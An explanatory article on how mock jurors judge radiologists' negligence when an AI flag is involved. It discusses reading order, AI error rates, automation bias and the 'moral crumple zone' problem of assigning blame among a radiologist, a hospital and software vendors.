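The researchers randomly assigned 282 adults to one of two versions. In one, the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the AI's flag. In the other, the radiologist read it both before and after seeing the flag, and reached the same wrong conclusion each time. Participants read that radiologists must use the care and skill ordinarily used "under the circumstances", then decided whether this radiologist had met that duty.

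| | Read once, after the flag | Read before and after the flag |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 142 | 140 |
| Found a breach of duty | 106 (nearly 75%) | 74 (53%) |

The difference is about 22 percentage points (95% confidence interval roughly 11 to 33, calculated from these counts), so chance is unlikely to explain it. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* says that jurors were almost 50% more likely to side against the radiologist after a single reading, but the counts give 41%. More than half of jurors still found a breach after two readings, about the same share as in the team's earlier work on a radiologist who used no AI.

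The participants were more forgiving of the more careful process even though the patient suffered the same harm in both versions. That is reasonable in a negligence case, but it is not evidence that reading twice catches more bleeds. One of the researchers, Michael Bernstein, told AJMC (2026) that practices face a trade-off, because a second reading takes longer but should reduce liability if the radiologist still misses something. To rely on this in court, a radiologist would need a record showing that the first reading came before the AI's result.

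The woman's case differs because her AI tool missed the bleed, so an earlier experiment by the same team is closer. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports that two groups, of 652 and 682 participants, judged a radiologist sued over a missed brain bleed or a missed cancer. When the AI and the radiologist both missed the bleed, half the participants sided with the patient, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025). That fell to a third among those told the AI's false omission rate, the share of its negative results that are wrong.

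In the earlier example of 1,000 head CTs, the false omission rate was about 0.6%. A radiologist's lawyer would want the jury to hear such a low rate because it makes trusting the tool look reasonable. Brian Sheppard, a law professor on the team, told AJMC (2026) that even simple error rates can strongly influence how juries see liability. But this rate would be misleading in the woman's case, because it describes suitable scans and the tool had received the wrong series. Her lawyer would have to explain that to the jury.

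Invented cases leave out most of a trial. Participants read a short account online, alone, without hearing the patient, rival experts or a lawyer's cross-examination. They did not have to agree on a verdict or set damages. With 75% against the radiologist, a typical jury of 12 would start with about nine members favoring the patient, and with 53%, about six. Discussion could change either split considerably. In England and most of Europe, judges decide these cases without a jury, so the percentages are an even weaker guide there.

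The study also measured whether participants found a breach of duty, which is only one part of negligence. They did not have to decide whether earlier detection would have prevented the damage, or how to divide the blame among a hospital and two software companies.

Radiologists may respond to these findings by simply agreeing with the AI. Grayson Baird, another of the researchers, said in Penn State's account that they may feel "the cost of disagreeing with it is too high". If a radiologist wrongly dismisses a flag, the flag becomes evidence against them. If they accept a false one, the patient may have an unnecessary scan, but a lawsuit is less likely. Legal pressure could therefore encourage the automation bias that human review is supposed to correct.

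### Can someone be responsible without control?

Critics of human oversight object that it can leave a named person to take the blame for a system they could not control. Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) calls this a "moral crumple zone" in a paper of that name. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, and she argues that a human operator can absorb the blame and so protect the technology and its makers.

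The objection is persuasive in the woman's case, but more for some of the errors than others. The radiologist had no reason to know about the routing update and could not have tested it. If the screen didn't show which series the tool had analysed, "no bleeding" would have looked like any other valid result, and the radiologist can't fairly be blamed for missing the fault. The American College of Radiology encourages manufacturers to show which images their software used, but does not require it.

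Reading the correct images, however, was the radiologist's own task, and those images were on the screen. Experts would have to judge whether 2.4 minutes was enough time. If it was, the routing error is little excuse. If it was not, the radiologist's liability depends largely on whether they could have stopped, asked for help or left scans for the next shift. Radiologists have formal authority to disagree with the AI, but they have little chance to use it if the hospital penalises them for reading slowly.

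One useful test is whether another competent radiologist with the same screen, time and powers would probably have caught the error. The British mammography study suggests that some errors would fail this test, since even experienced readers overlooked most of the cancers that the AI had missed. That finding may not apply to head CTs, and the readers were not being judged in court. Still, if most good readers fail under the same conditions, replacing or punishing one of them will not prevent the next miss, and whoever set the conditions is better placed to prevent it.

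The reply to the objection is that one person must be responsible for the clinical judgement. Someone has to weigh the scan against the patient's history, change the report if it is wrong, and answer when the patient asks what happened. If the radiologist, hospital and two companies are all vaguely responsible, each can assume that another has checked. The radiologist who read the images is the natural person to take responsibility for the diagnosis, and few patients would accept a report if nobody did.

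This is a good argument for naming the person who makes the diagnosis, but not for making that person liable for the routing rule or the staffing. The law already separates these responsibilities to some extent. Negligence depends on what was reasonable in the circumstances, and a hospital can be liable for its own failures as well as its employees'. Article 26 goes further by requiring that the people who oversee the AI have authority and support. Its weakness is that it sets no minimum reading time and leaves hospitals free to organise their own resources.

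The personal consequences of a missed error can also be uneven. An NHS trust normally pays the compensation for an employed radiologist, although the professional regulator may still investigate. Many American radiologists work for independent practices, carry their own insurance and are named in lawsuits. A settlement paid on their behalf goes into a national database that hospitals consult when hiring. A software company can use its contract to pass its costs to the hospital.

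A hospital can make the division of liability fairer by writing down, before the tool goes live, who is responsible for each decision. The radiologist would be responsible for the reading, a named manager for staffing, and a named member of the IT team for the routing rules. That IT team member would also have the power to switch the tool off. The contracts with the two companies should require notice of every update and access to the logs after an injury. These arrangements would not bind a patient, who could still sue anyone whose carelessness harmed her, but they would show the court who had the power to prevent each error.
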